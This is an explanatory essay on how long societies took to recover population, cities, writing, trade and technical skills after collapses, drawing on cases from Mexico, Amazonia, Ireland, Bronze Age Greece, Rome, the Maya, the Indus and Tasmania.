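Mexico has the clearest record of a population recovering. *The Oxford Encyclopedia of Economic History* (2003) gives a population of 10 to 30 million in 1519, the year the Spanish arrived, and 1.1 million in 1605. The population then grew to 2.6 million in 1700, 6 million in 1800, 9.7 million in 1877 and 19.7 million in 1940. The date of recovery depends on which estimate for 1519 one accepts. The lowest in the table, 4.5 million, comes from scholars who argue that the population was small before the conquest.

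| Population in 1519 (millions) | Mexico regained it around | Years after 1519 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1766 | 247 |
| 10 | 1879 | 360 |
| 20 | 1941 | 422 |
| 30 | 1953 | 434 |

Country Studies' *Population*, from the US Library of Congress, starts from a population of 20 million and also puts the recovery in 1940. Raising the starting figure from 10 to 30 million delays the recovery by only about 75 years, because the population was growing quickly by the time it reached those levels.

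The recovery formula fits Mexico well. The population grew by an average of 0.86% a year, from 1.1 million in 1605 to 20 million in 1941. That was faster than England's growth after 1450, but Mexico had lost far more people. The 1605 figure apparently counts only Indigenous people, while the later ones count everyone, so growth in the seventeenth century was probably slower than the series implies.

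Modern public health also shortened the last stage of recovery. Mexico's yearly death rate fell from 33 per 1,000 people in 1905–1910 to 23 in 1940 and 10 in 1970. Population growth passed 3% a year in the 1950s. Without those changes, a population that started at 30 million would have taken much longer to regain its numbers.

These dates are for Mexico's total population, which includes many people partly or wholly descended from Europeans and Africans. The Indigenous population is harder to track because its definition changed. In the 2020 census, 23.2 million people identified as Indigenous, but only 7.4 million spoke an Indigenous language. The Indigenous population may have recovered if everyone who identifies as Indigenous is counted. If only speakers of Indigenous languages are counted, it has not, unless one accepts a very low estimate for 1519.

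### Fast recoveries in Brazil

The quickest well-documented recoveries are among Indigenous peoples of Brazil who first had lasting peaceful contact with outsiders in the twentieth century. *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* (Hamilton, Walker and Kesler, 2014) uses censuses of 238 surviving societies, many with only a few hundred members. The 22 groups with earlier estimates had been 5.5 times larger an average of 45 years before contact. Another sample of 24 groups shrank by a further 43% after contact and reached their lowest numbers about nine years later.

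Together, those averages imply a loss of about 90%. Most of the surviving populations then grew by 3–4% a year, among the fastest human growth rates recorded. At that pace, a population recovers from a 90% loss in 58 to 77 years. After a loss of similar size, Mexico's population took more than three centuries to recover from its low point.

*Demographic synchrony increases the vulnerability of human societies to collapse* (Hamilton and Walker, 2025), a later study of Brazilian censuses, found similar growth. It averaged 3.2% a year across 1,353 periods of population change in 228 groups. Some of this growth came from outsiders joining a group or from two shrunken groups merging, which does not increase the regional population.

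Populations recovered partly because the epidemics died down. *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) draws on records of 117 epidemics in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008. Epidemics struck less often and killed a smaller share of people the longer a society had been in contact with outsiders.

Medicine probably helped too, although the evidence is mixed. Hamilton and colleagues found that groups contacted later, or living closer to roads and towns, did not recover significantly faster, but they admit that these are poor measures of access to health care. All the growth rates in that part of their study date from after 1923, so they could not compare recovery with and without modern medicine. Walker and colleagues found that epidemic death rates fell over calendar time as well as with time since contact,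 as one would expect if treatment and vaccination were improving.

Applying growth of 3–4% to large premodern societies would therefore be a mistake. These small groups usually had plenty of land for their reduced numbers, and the outside world did not collapse with them. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that earlier human populations could also rebound quickly from very low numbers. That is plausible for small groups surrounded by empty land, but neither England nor Mexico grew nearly that fast in the first century after its losses.

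Growth tends to be steadier in larger populations, because one family's bad year matters less among thousands, but Hamilton and Walker found that size helped less than expected. A population 16 times larger would have swings in growth a quarter as big if people's births and deaths were independent of each other, but in the Brazilian groups the swings were half as big, because neighbours share the same food, land and infections. Hamilton and Walker argue that this helps to explain why large states collapsed, but they are extrapolating a very long way from their data, in which the typical group had about 400 members.

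All these rates come from societies that survived, and they exclude the roughly three-quarters of known societies in Brazil that died out after Europeans arrived. The survivors' populations typically fell to a low of 108 people before rebounding. Hamilton and colleagues take this to suggest that roughly 100 people are enough for a group to survive, but nobody knows how many groups of 100 died out. In their simulations, a group of two people at contact had a 98% chance of dying out within a century, while a group of more than 500 had almost no chance of dying out.

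The growth rate doesn't matter for the societies that vanished, because the formula applies only when some survivors stay together as a group. Some members of these societies may have joined other peoples or the wider Brazilian population, so a society could end without everyone in it dying.

### Ireland's missing recovery

Ireland's population has not returned to its earlier level, even though the initial loss was fairly small. The 1841 census counted 8.2 million people on the island. From 1845 a disease destroyed the potato crop the poor depended on, and in the famine that followed about a million people died and at least a million emigrated. By 1851 the population was 6.6 million, 20% lower than in 1841. With growth of 0.5% a year, it would have recovered by about 1895.

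Ireland's population kept falling until the 1920s, when it was about 4.2 million, and it hardly changed for the next forty years. Births outnumbered deaths for most of this time, but emigration more than cancelled the gain. Parents increasingly passed a farm to a single heir, and many of the other children could not afford to marry at home. The United States and Britain offered work, and earlier emigrants sent money home for the fare.

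The famine killed about one in eight people in Ireland and led to a fall in population of almost half, most of it after the famine had ended. The number of people of Irish descent did not fall in the same way, since tens of millions of Americans now report Irish ancestry.

The censuses of 2021 in Northern Ireland and 2022 in the Republic together counted just over 7 million people, still 14% below the 1841 figure. The island's population has grown by about 0.8% a year since 1961, partly through immigration. If it keeps growing at that rate, the population will pass its old peak around 2040, almost two centuries after the potato crop failed.

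## How long did cities, writing and trade take to return after a regional collapse?

Ireland lost nearly half its people but kept its towns, courts and schools. A regional collapse often destroys these too, and they return at different times. Greece went without writing for about 400 years, and South Asia went without cities for about 1,300. The Maya kept both writing and cities, but most of their southern heartland never regained its former population. In each case, it also matters whether local people rebuilt what they had lost or outsiders brought it.

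### Greece and its neighbours after 1200 BC

In the thirteenth century BC, the rulers of the eastern Mediterranean and the Near East exchanged letters, gifts and metals. Within a few decades of 1200 BC, much of this network had broken up. Fires destroyed the palaces at Mycenae and Pylos in Greece and the port of Ugarit in Syria, and the Hittites abandoned their capital in central Turkey. Historians blame some mixture of drought, earthquakes, famine, disease and invasion.

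Until the collapse, the Greek palaces collected taxes in kind, stored food and employed specialist craftsmen. Tainter quotes a count of known settlements in Greece that falls from 320 in the thirteenth century to 130 in the twelfth and 40 in the eleventh. The real fall was probably smaller, because the plain pottery of the eleventh century is hard to recognise and surveys easily miss small villages.

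Greeks also stopped writing. Linear B had nearly 90 signs for syllables, along with picture signs for goods such as wool, oil and chariots. The surviving clay tablets are almost all palace accounts of livestock, rations, land and bronze. Nobody has found a letter, law or poem in the script. A few dozen scribes at each palace probably did most of the writing, so when the palaces burned, both the scribes and the people who needed their accounts disappeared.

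The Greeks regained writing by borrowing the alphabet of the Phoenicians, who lived on the coast of modern Lebanon, and used some of its consonant letters for vowels. The earliest clear examples are scratched on pots from about 775–750 BC, a little over 400 years after the palaces fell. Some are lines of verse or owners' names, so private people were now using writing for their own purposes, whereas the palaces had used it to keep accounts.

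The gap in Greek writing may have been shorter than 400 years. Early alphabetic writing on leather or wood would have rotted, and a few scholars use the shapes of the letters to date the Greek borrowing of the alphabet to the eleventh century BC. Greek speakers on Cyprus may never have stopped writing for long. An inscription from around 1000 BC on a bronze spit there gives the Greek name Opheltas in a local syllabic script.

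Trade started to recover sooner. By about 950 BC, families at Lefkandi, on the Greek island of Euboea, were burying their dead with jewellery and bronzes from the Near East. Lead from distant silver smelting began a sustained rise in Greenland ice around 1000 BC, as Phoenicians moved into the western Mediterranean (McConnell, Wilson and colleagues, 2018, *Lead pollution recorded in Greenland ice indicates European emissions tracked plagues, wars*). These are signs of revival, and trade could have taken much longer to regain its old volume. In an article for ASOR, an American society for research on the ancient Near East, the archaeologist Eric Cline dates the revival of a Mediterranean-wide network to about four centuries after the collapse.

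### Why the same collapse had such different results

In *After 1177 B.C.* (2024), Cline follows eight societies through those four centuries. The Hittite empire and the Greek palace states disappeared, while Egypt and Assyria survived and kept writing. Egypt kept its kings, temples and scribes, but drought reduced the flow of the Nile, the economy slowed, and the country lost military power and suffered a series of coups, according to Publishers Weekly's review of the book. Assyria shrank to its heartland on the Tigris, and its kings began to win back territory in the late tenth century BC.

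The Phoenicians gained from the collapse. Ugarit had been one of their main competitors, and with the palaces gone, independent merchants could trade where royal agents once had. Audioboom's *Factors of Survival*, which summarises an interview with Cline, adds that the Phoenicians used their profits to buy off the Assyrians.

With only eight societies to compare, almost any feature that three survivors shared can look like a cause. Cline, for example, partly credits great rivers for the survival of Egypt, Assyria and Babylonia, since the Hittites had nothing comparable, but the Phoenicians prospered without one.

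Library Journal's review of the same book lists the Mycenaeans and Minoans among the societies that never recovered. This is true of their palaces, which nobody rebuilt as centres of government. But Greeks lived in the same valleys throughout, and by the fifth century BC Athens was far larger than any Mycenaean town. The Hittite empire also ended and its cuneiform records stopped, but small states in southern Turkey and Syria kept some Hittite traditions and went on carving inscriptions in hieroglyphs for about 500 years.

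### The western Roman Empire

The last emperor in Italy lost his throne in 476, after Goths, Vandals, Franks and others had taken over most of the western provinces. The eastern half of the empire, ruled from Constantinople, kept its taxes, army and gold coinage and lasted until 1453. Western Europe therefore always had a large, literate, urban state nearby.

The best-known measure of the western collapse is the population of Rome. In 2 BC, the emperor Augustus gave free grain to about 200,000 male citizens. Including families, slaves and foreigners, most historians estimate that the city had about a million people. By the middle of the sixth century, after long wars between Justinian's armies and the Goths, perhaps 30,000 remained. A census in the 1520s recorded about 55,000, and the population didn't pass a million again until the 1930s.

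A lower estimate of ancient Rome's peak population hardly changes the date when the city recovered. Glenn Storey (1997) used housing densities at Pompeii and Ostia to estimate that ancient Rome had only about 450,000 people. Modern Rome reached that number around 1905, less than 30 years before it reached a million.

Rome's size is a poor guide to the prosperity of the west, however, because the state fed the city with grain collected as tax in Africa and Egypt, and the city shrank as those shipments ended. Other cities grew large much sooner. Córdoba, in Muslim Spain, probably had more than 100,000 people by the mid-tenth century, about 400 years after Rome fell below that size. Around 1800, London became the first western European city since antiquity to reach a million people.

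### Did ordinary life get worse?

In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), the historian Bryan Ward-Perkins argues that Rome's fall brought a severe material decline. In Roman Italy, even peasants used well-made pottery, and farmers put tiled roofs on barns as well as houses. After the fifth and sixth centuries, such things became rare. Ward-Perkins thinks tiles may not have been as common again in Italy for a thousand years. In Britain, the decline was faster and deeper. Roman rule ended around 410, and within a few decades people had stopped using coins in daily trade, building in brick, and making pottery on a large scale. He argues that the British economy fell below its pre-Roman level.

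Other historians stress what continued. In *The World of Late Antiquity* (1971), Peter Brown described the centuries from about 200 to 700 as a period of religious and cultural creativity. Bishops ran many of the old towns, and the new kings employed Roman officials and issued laws in Latin. Writing never disappeared from Italy, Gaul or Spain. In eastern Britain, little was written except a few short texts in runes until missionaries from Rome brought Latin back in 597.

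The two accounts mostly describe different things, and Ward-Perkins has the stronger evidence on the economy. Potsherds and tiles survive in enormous numbers from poor farms as well as rich villas, whereas laws and sermons come from a small elite. Chris Wickham's *Framing the Early Middle Ages* (2005), which compares regions from Ireland to Egypt, also finds that production became simpler and more local in most of the west. Wickham attributes much of this change to weaker states and poorer landowners, whose spending had supported large workshops.

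Peasants may have eaten better after the Roman Empire fell in the west, even if they lost goods such as tiled roofs. Nikola Koepke and Joerg Baten (2005) compared the heights of skeletons across Europe and found that people were taller in the fifth and sixth centuries than under the empire. Taller newcomers from the north may explain some of the change. Lower taxes, more land for each family, and more meat and milk could explain the rest.

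### Shipwrecks and lead

Shipwreck counts are reasonable evidence of heavy traffic at the Roman peak, but they can't be used to date the recovery of trade. A. J. Parker's 1992 catalogue of ancient Mediterranean wrecks lists nearly 1,200, with a peak in the first centuries BC and AD and a long decline afterwards. Divers usually find a wreck by its heap of amphorae, the clay jars in which merchants shipped wine and oil. Merchants gradually switched to wooden barrels, which rot, so later wrecks are harder to find.

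Lead pollution is the best-dated evidence. Roman miners got most of their silver from lead ore, and smelting it released lead into the air, some of which fell on Greenland. McConnell and colleagues melted 423 metres of ice core and took more than 21,000 precise lead readings. They could date the readings from the Roman period to within a year or two. They used a model of winds to estimate how much lead Europe had emitted.

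Lead emissions under the early Roman emperors were nearly four times as high as in the last decades of the Republic. They plunged when the Antonine plague, probably smallpox, arrived in 165. During the political crisis of the third century, they reached their lowest level since 900 BC. The first major recovery came only around 750, with new mining at Melle in France and in Derbyshire.

Lead emissions fell about three centuries before the western empire collapsed, while emperors still ruled from Britain to Syria. McConnell and colleagues treat these emissions as a guide to the wider economy, particularly when silver is an important part of the currency. Silver lost that importance during the long period of low emissions. By the fourth century the Romans relied mainly on gold and copper-alloy coins, so they could trade a good deal without mining much new silver.

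Lead returned to its Roman level around 1200, according to *Rise and spread of lead-silver metallurgy deciphered from peatland archives* (Delile, Dendievel and colleagues, 2026), which cites detailed records from ice and lakes. That is about 1,000 years after the Antonine plague, or 700 after the last western emperor. The paper's own index counts how many known ore deposits match the chemical fingerprint of the lead in 19 European peat records. It fell from about 63 in late Roman times, already about half the early Roman figure, to 42 between 500 and 1000, then rose to 91 by 1300 and 130 by 1500. The index therefore did not regain its Roman peak until after 1300. The date of 1200 is the better estimate, because the index averages over periods of two to five centuries and does not measure tonnes of metal.

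Even that date may be too early for silver production itself. According to McConnell and colleagues, the Greenland site is about twice as sensitive to smelting in Germany west of the Rhine as to smelting in southern Spain, and up to five times as sensitive to smelting east of the Rhine. Medieval production was concentrated in Germany and Britain, so if Roman production was concentrated in Spain, as most archaeologists think, the same amount of lead in the ice would represent less metal in medieval times than in Roman times. The bias would be smaller if Delile and colleagues are right that northern mines were more important to Rome than scholars have assumed, a view they base on finding little Spanish lead in their peat. They also find that early medieval miners mostly worked the old Roman districts, so the recovery was largely local.

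Lead is an even worse guide to prosperity in modern times. McConnell, Chellman and colleagues (2019), in *Pervasive Arctic lead pollution suggests substantial growth in medieval silver production*, report that pollution controls have cut lead in the Arctic by more than 80% since the 1970s. Someone with only the ice core might mistake this drop for an economic collapse.

### Morris's index of social development

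The historian Ian Morris combined four measures into an index in *Why the West Rules—For Now* (2010) and *The Measure of Civilization* (2013). The index scores the most developed part of western Eurasia on energy use per person, the size of the largest city, military power and information technology. Each measure can earn up to 250 points, which is the score for the highest level anywhere in the year 2000.

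On Morris's index of social development, the west falls from 43 points in the Roman period to about 28 by the year 700, and does not pass 43 again until the eighteenth century. Most of the Roman score comes from energy use. Morris estimates that people at the centre of the Roman world each used 31,000 kilocalories a day, including fuel, fodder and materials as well as food. This is worth 34 points, on a scale where the maximum for 2000, 230,000 kilocalories, is worth 250. A city of a million people adds another 9 points, and the other two measures add almost nothing.

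This recovery time of more than 1,500 years depends heavily on an uncertain estimate of Roman energy use. Energy makes up nearly four-fifths of Rome's score, but Morris had to estimate it from evidence on diet, buildings and industry. The economic historian Paolo Malanima has argued for a much lower Roman figure, which would lower the peak the west had to regain and so shorten its recovery.

The index also tracks whichever region was most developed at the time. After Rome shrank, the largest cities in Morris's "West" included Constantinople, Baghdad and Córdoba. The index shows when any part of western Eurasia matched Rome at its height, so it cannot show how long Gaul or Britain took to regain their own Roman level.

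### The Maya lowlands

Classic Maya kings put up stone monuments with exact dates, so archaeologists can follow the collapse city by city. The last known royal date at Palenque is 799, at Copán 822, at Tikal 869 and at Toniná 909. People had largely abandoned many of the old centres by 1000, according to *Ancient Lowland Maya neighborhoods*.

Large towns never disappeared from the Maya world. Chichén Itzá, in northern Yucatán, was at its height around 900–1050, after many southern cities had emptied. Mayapán, also in the north, had perhaps 15,000 people or more before it broke up in the mid-fifteenth century. The Maya stopped carving dated royal monuments, but scribes kept writing bark-paper books until the Spanish conquest. The Spanish friar Diego de Landa burned many of these books in 1562, and colonial rule did far more than the Classic collapse to end the script.

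The lasting loss was in the population of the south and centre. Researchers now estimate the earlier population using lidar, which scans the ground from an aircraft with laser pulses and reveals buildings under the forest. They count the structures, estimate what share were houses in use at the same time, and multiply by an assumed number of people per house.

Estimates of the Maya population have risen quickly. Most researchers used to accept about 5 million people, according to National Geographic's *Laser Scans Reveal Maya "Megalopolis" Below Guatemalan Jungle*. A survey of 2,144 square kilometres then led to an estimate of 7–11 million, which Science News' *Laser mapping shows the surprising complexity of the Maya civilization* describes as a minimum. Tulane University's *Ancient Maya population may have topped 16 million, Tulane research shows* reports that in 2025 some of the same researchers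 raised the estimate to 9.5–16 million people, living in an area of 95,000 square kilometres between AD 600 and 900.

The latest range implies 100 to 168 people per square kilometre. Petén, the Guatemalan department that covers much of the old heartland, had about 15 per square kilometre in the 2018 census. More than 1,100 years after the collapse, its density is only 9–15% of the Classic level. Even using the old estimate of 5 million, the figure is under 30%. Petén had fewer than 30,000 people in the early 1960s, and most of its modern growth has come from migrants.

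### Why did people not go back?

In *Classic Period collapse of the Central Maya Lowlands* (2012), the geographer B. L. Turner and the archaeologist Jeremy Sabloff attribute the collapse to a combination of causes. The Maya had cleared and altered so much land that they made a drying climate worse. At about the same time, merchants began shipping goods around the peninsula by sea instead of carrying them across it. Conflict increased, the elite lost control, and people chose to move elsewhere.

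Drought alone cannot explain why the south stayed empty, because the north is drier. Northern towns could draw water from natural sinkholes and wells, whereas many cities in the interior uplands stored rain in large reservoirs that took organised labour to maintain. A few returning families could not easily have repaired these reservoirs. Northern towns were also closer to the new sea routes and to coastal salt beds.

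Permanent damage to the land is an unlikely explanation. Andreas Mueller and colleagues (2010) studied sediment from Lake Petén Itzá and found that the surrounding forest had grown back within 80 to 260 years. People could probably have farmed much of the interior again by 1200.

The loss of trade and of the reservoirs fits the evidence better, though nobody has tested either explanation thoroughly. In Harvard Gazette's *New clues about how and why the Maya culture collapsed* (2020), Turner says that researchers need to learn why people stayed away before they can properly understand the collapse. *Archaeological landscape, settlement dynamics, and sociopolitical organization in the Chactún area* reports that lidar revealed a densely modified landscape in southern Mexico that later people had hardly touched after it was abandoned.

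Part of the south stayed populated through the ninth century. The Itza Maya held an independent kingdom around Lake Petén Itzá until Spain conquered it in 1697, and war and disease then destroyed much of its population. So some of the empty land that later travellers saw had been empty for only a century or two.

### The Indus cities

From about 2600 to 1900 BC, the Indus civilisation covered much of what is now Pakistan and north-western India. Its largest city, Mohenjo-daro, had perhaps 40,000 people, with brick houses, wells and covered drains. Merchants across the region used the same stone weights and stamped goods with seals. After 1900 BC people left the big cities, and the seals, standard weights and script fell out of use over the next few centuries.

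Archaeologists measure the change mainly by counting settlements, and the counts suggest that many people moved east. Gregory Possehl found that known sites in Sindh, the region around Mohenjo-daro, fell from 86 to 6, while sites in the eastern part of the Indus area rose from 218 to 853. Nearly all the new sites were villages or small towns. People may also have occupied them for less time, which would exaggerate the rise. A weaker monsoon and changes in the rivers probably encouraged the move.

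Large cities returned to South Asia around 600 BC, about 1,300 years after the Indus cities declined. Most grew up in the Ganges plain, more than 1,000 kilometres east of Mohenjo-daro, which never recovered. These cities relied on rice and iron tools. Local people built them, and some crafts and crops had continued since Indus times, but the cities were laid out differently and belonged to new kingdoms with a different political order.

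The gap in writing was at least as long. Persia conquered the Indus valley in the late sixth century BC, and its officials probably wrote there in Aramaic, the empire's administrative language. The earliest long texts in Indian scripts are the edicts of the emperor Ashoka, from about 250 BC. Of the two Indian scripts he used, Kharosthi clearly developed from Aramaic, but the origin of Brahmi, the ancestor of most modern Indian scripts, is disputed.

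The Indus people may have had no writing to lose. Their inscriptions average about five signs, and nobody has deciphered them. Steve Farmer, Richard Sproat and Michael Witzel (2004) argued that the signs were religious or political symbols that did not record speech. Most specialists still think they were some form of writing, but the texts are so short that the question is hard to settle. Learning was also possible without writing. Priests preserved the Vedas, a very large body of hymns and ritual texts, for centuries by memorising them.

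Long-distance trade shrank too. Mesopotamian texts from the third millennium BC mention ships from Meluhha, which was probably the Indus region, but these references stop after about 1800 BC. Some Indian goods still reached the west. Egyptian embalmers put peppercorns, which then grew only in India, in the nose of Ramesses II, who died in 1213 BC.

### Rapa Nui, a famous collapse that probably never happened

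Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, is one of the main examples in Jared Diamond's *Collapse*. In his account, a population of up to 15,000 cut down the island's trees, ran short of food and turned to war and cannibalism in the 1600s. About 3,000 or fewer remained when Europeans arrived in 1722.

Ancient DNA contradicts the claim that Rapa Nui's population crashed in the 1600s. Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders who probably lived before the 1860s. A population crash leaves later generations with fewer ancestors, which changes which genetic variants they inherit together. The researchers simulated island histories with no crash and others with a crash in the 1600s that left 10% or 50% of the people alive. The real genomes matched the histories with no crash,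 in which a small founding population grew by less than 0.3% a year.

This is strong evidence against the loss of half the population or more, though the method could miss a smaller decline. Other evidence suggests that the island never had 15,000 people. *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis* (Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues, 2024) used satellite images to map the gardens that islanders had covered with stones to protect their crops. The gardens took up much less land than earlier researchers had claimed, and probably could not have fed so many people.

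Easter Island's well-documented collapse came in the 1860s. Peruvian slave raiders took about a third of the islanders, smallpox followed, and the population fell to about 110. The raids and disease also killed the last people who could read rongorongo, the island's script or system of signs. The island had more than 3,000 residents again by about 2000, partly because of migration from Chile, but nobody can read rongorongo today.

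### Recovery times compared

The dates below are approximate, and each gap runs from the loss of the level named in the first column to its return.

| What returned | Lost by | Back by | Gap (years) | How it returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin writing in eastern Britain | 450 | 600 | 150 | Missionaries from Rome |
| A trade network across the Mediterranean | 1200 BC | 800 BC | 400 | Largely Phoenician merchants |
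| Writing in mainland Greece | 1200 BC | 775 BC | 425 | The Phoenician alphabet |
| A city of 100,000 in the former western empire | 550 | 950 | 400 | Growth of Córdoba under Muslim rule |
| Lead pollution at the early Roman level | 165 | 1200 | 1,035 | Mostly mining in old districts |
| A city of a million in western Europe | 400 | 1800 | 1,400 | Growth of London |
| A million people in the city of Rome | 400 | 1930s | More than 1,500 | Growth of the modern capital |
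| 43 points on Morris's index | 200 | 1700s | More than 1,500 | Growth of north-western Europe |
| Large towns in the Maya lowlands | Never lost | – | 0 | Northern towns continued |
| The Classic population density of Petén | 900 | Not yet | More than 1,100 | Partial regrowth through migration |
| Large cities in South Asia | 1900 BC | 600 BC | 1,300 | Local growth in the Ganges plain |
| Writing in South Asia, if the Indus signs were writing | 1900 BC | 500–250 BC | 1,400–1,650 | Partly from Aramaic |

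Writing returned fastest where people had regular contact with a society that still used it. Britain had literate Christian neighbours across the Channel, and Greeks traded with Phoenicians. South Asia was farther from the literate states of the Near East and went without writing for over a thousand years. Three cases are too few to prove that contact caused the faster recovery, but no one in these regions is known to have revived the lost script.

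Archaeologists have studied Rome, the Maya, the Indus cities and the Bronze Age Mediterranean intensively and can date the loss and return of several things in each, which makes these cases useful for measuring recovery. But they are a poor sample for estimating how long recovery usually took, since a long gap is part of what makes a collapse famous. When central government broke down in Egypt around 2180 BC, kings reunited the country after little more than a century, and scribes used the same script throughout. Few people outside Egyptology have heard of this interval, which historians call the First Intermediate Period.

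Ruins also bias the record toward slow recoveries. Mohenjo-daro and Tikal are spectacular because nobody built a modern city on top of them. Where people soon returned, they reused the stone and covered the old streets, destroying much of the evidence of a collapse.

Some slow recoveries are missing as well. Between about 4100 and 3600 BC, farmers in what is now Ukraine built settlements of up to 300 hectares, larger than Mohenjo-daro by most estimates. They then abandoned these settlements, and the region had no settlement of comparable size for about 3,000 years. Few general books on collapse discuss these sites, perhaps because their builders left no texts, palaces or stone monuments.

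## How is technical knowledge lost, and how was it regained?

Practical skills can disappear from a region just as Linear B did, and researchers have two main explanations. Either a community has too few learners to make up for the mistakes people make in copying one another, or it goes so long without needing a skill that the last people who know it die. In most well-dated cases, other communities kept the skill, and the community that lost it relearned it from them.

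### How a smaller group could lose a skill it still needs

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich modeled the first explanation mathematically in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). Suppose every young net-maker in a community tries to copy the best net-maker of the previous generation. Most end up less skilled than their teacher, because they misremember steps or misjudge what matters. Occasionally, a learner surpasses the teacher by making a lucky mistake or trying something that works. A larger group of learners produces more of these improvements, and the next generation copies the best net-maker among them.

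The average skill of the group then changes in each generation by

−a + b(0.577 + ln N)

Here a is the copying loss, or how far the most common copy falls short of the teacher's skill, b is the spread of the copies, and N is the number of learners. The constant 0.577 comes from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that Henrich used to describe how good the copies are. A wide spread helps the group because it produces some excellent copies as well as some terrible ones, and the next generation imitates only the best.

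Average skill holds steady when the number of learners, N, equals exp(a/b − 0.577). If a/b is 8, a group needs about 1,670 learners to avoid losing skill. With 4,000 learners, average skill rises by 0.87b per generation, and with 1,000 it falls by 0.52b.

| Difficulty of the skill (a/b) | Learners needed to keep it |
|---|---|
| 6 | 230 |
| 7 | 620 |
| 8 | 1,670 |
| 9 | 4,550 |
| 10 | 12,400 |

A fall from 4,000 learners to 1,000 therefore turns improvement into decline only for skills with a/b between about 7.5 and 8.9. Easier skills keep improving, though more slowly, and harder ones were already declining. Henrich uses this to explain why a community might make better stone tools while forgetting how to make more complicated things.

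The table also shows that the model is sensitive to small errors in judging how hard a skill is, because each increase of 1 in a/b multiplies the number of learners needed by 2.7. Henrich hoped that archaeologists would estimate a and b by experiment. Without such estimates, a researcher can choose values after the fact that make the model fit almost any loss.

### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. About 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. Henrich subtracted children and older people, assumed that men and women practised different crafts, and estimated that each skill had about 800 learners. The Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. People across the strait had most of these and hundreds more, including nets, barbed spears, spear-throwers, boomerangs and bone tools.

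Many of the missing tools may never have reached Tasmania. Shell fish-hooks, for example, came into use in south-eastern Australia only in the last 2,000 years or so. According to *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016), bone points are the only kind of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up. At Rocky Cape, in the north-west, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared from the island between about 4,000 and 3,000 years ago.

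Fish bones also vanish from Tasmanian sites by about 3,800 years ago, and Europeans later reported that the islanders were disgusted by the idea of eating fish. One archaeologist has suggested that the earlier fish bones came from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered. Henrich replies that the later layers still contain seal bones but no fish bones, which is a good reason to think people did stop fishing.

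Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave up things they no longer needed. Seals and seabirds may have been better food than fish, and grease may have kept people warmer than clothes in a wet climate. Henrich compares them with the Yahgan and Ona of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, who lived on a colder coast and ate similar animals. The Yahgan and Ona used bows, nets, barbed spears, fishing lines and sewn skin clothing. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in touch with larger groups to the north. The comparison makes it hard to believe that all these tools were useless on a cold coast, but it can't show which of them the Tasmanians once had.

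Henrich's model predicts that the hardest skills disappear first, so it doesn't explain well why Tasmanians stopped making bone points, which were easy to make. A toolmaker broke a long bone and ground the end to a point. Vaesen and colleagues note that Tasmanians kept weaving baskets and building bark canoes and waterproof shelters, all of which are harder. Henrich's partial answer is that people probably used some of the bone tools to make warm clothing. If they forgot how to sew, they would have stopped making the tools too.

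The timing also fits the model poorly, because bone tools lasted at least 6,000 years, or about 240 generations, after the sea cut Tasmania off. If isolation caused the loss, each generation must have lost very little skill, which would happen only if the population was just below the threshold. Tasmania is therefore weak evidence for the model, because the only certain loss was of an easy skill and came thousands of years after the supposed cause.

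### Do larger populations have more complicated tools?

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) tested the idea on ten island societies in the Pacific, in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*. They counted the kinds of fishing tool each society had around the time of early European contact, and the number of parts in each tool. These are five of the ten:

| Society | People | Contact with other islands | Kinds of fishing tool | Average parts per tool |
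|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malekula | 1,100 | Low | 13 | 3.2 |
| Santa Cruz | 3,600 | Low | 24 | 4.0 |
| Yap | 4,800 | High | 43 | 5.0 |
| Trobriand Islands | 8,000 | High | 19 | 4.0 |
| Hawaii | 275,000 | Low | 71 | 6.6 |

Islands with larger populations generally had more kinds of tools, even when Hawaii, which had by far the most people, is excluded. Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula but only about five and a half times as many kinds of tools. If the same relationship holds when a population falls, a society that lost half its people would lose only about a fifth of its tool types. That assumption is very uncertain, because a comparison between islands does not show what happened on any one island when its population fell.

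Studies on the continents disagree about whether population size affects the variety of tools people use. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), by Mark Collard and colleagues, found that population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tool types among 40 groups of farmers and herders. *Tool use as adaptation* (2013), by the same team, found that North American hunter-gatherers had more types of tools where the food supply was riskier, regardless of population size. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other explanation. Only the Pacific study and the study of farmers and herders supported population size as an explanation.

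Even those two studies' results may have a different explanation. Larger societies usually have more specialists, who can spend years mastering a single craft, and neither study accounted for this. If specialization is why larger societies have more complicated tools, the number of people copying one another may matter little.

*Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2016) argues in reply that most of the negative studies used the wrong measure of population. The model depends on how many people share information, but the studies counted the members of each group, even where neighbouring groups met and traded constantly. *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures* (Derex and Mesoudi, 2020) adds that some of the negative studies share the same data, so counting them separately exaggerates the evidence against the model. It also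 notes that risk and population could both matter, since a harsh environment gives people a reason to make more tools and a large population makes it easier to keep the skills.

The objection about contact is reasonable, but it makes the model hard to test. Few studies measure contact well, so supporters can blame almost any negative result on unrecorded contact.

The two sides also disagree about how people learn. Vaesen and colleagues cite simulations in which population size makes no difference if everyone learns only from a parent or copies whatever is most common. Henrich's original paper had already considered people who learn partly from their parents, and found that this slows the gain or loss of skill without changing the number of learners needed. Field studies support this assumption. Children usually learn first from their parents and later from experts, as Aka boys in central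 Africa do when they learn from great elephant hunters. Henrich and colleagues have the better case here, but they left the discussion of Tasmania, where their critics' case is strongest, to a separate paper.

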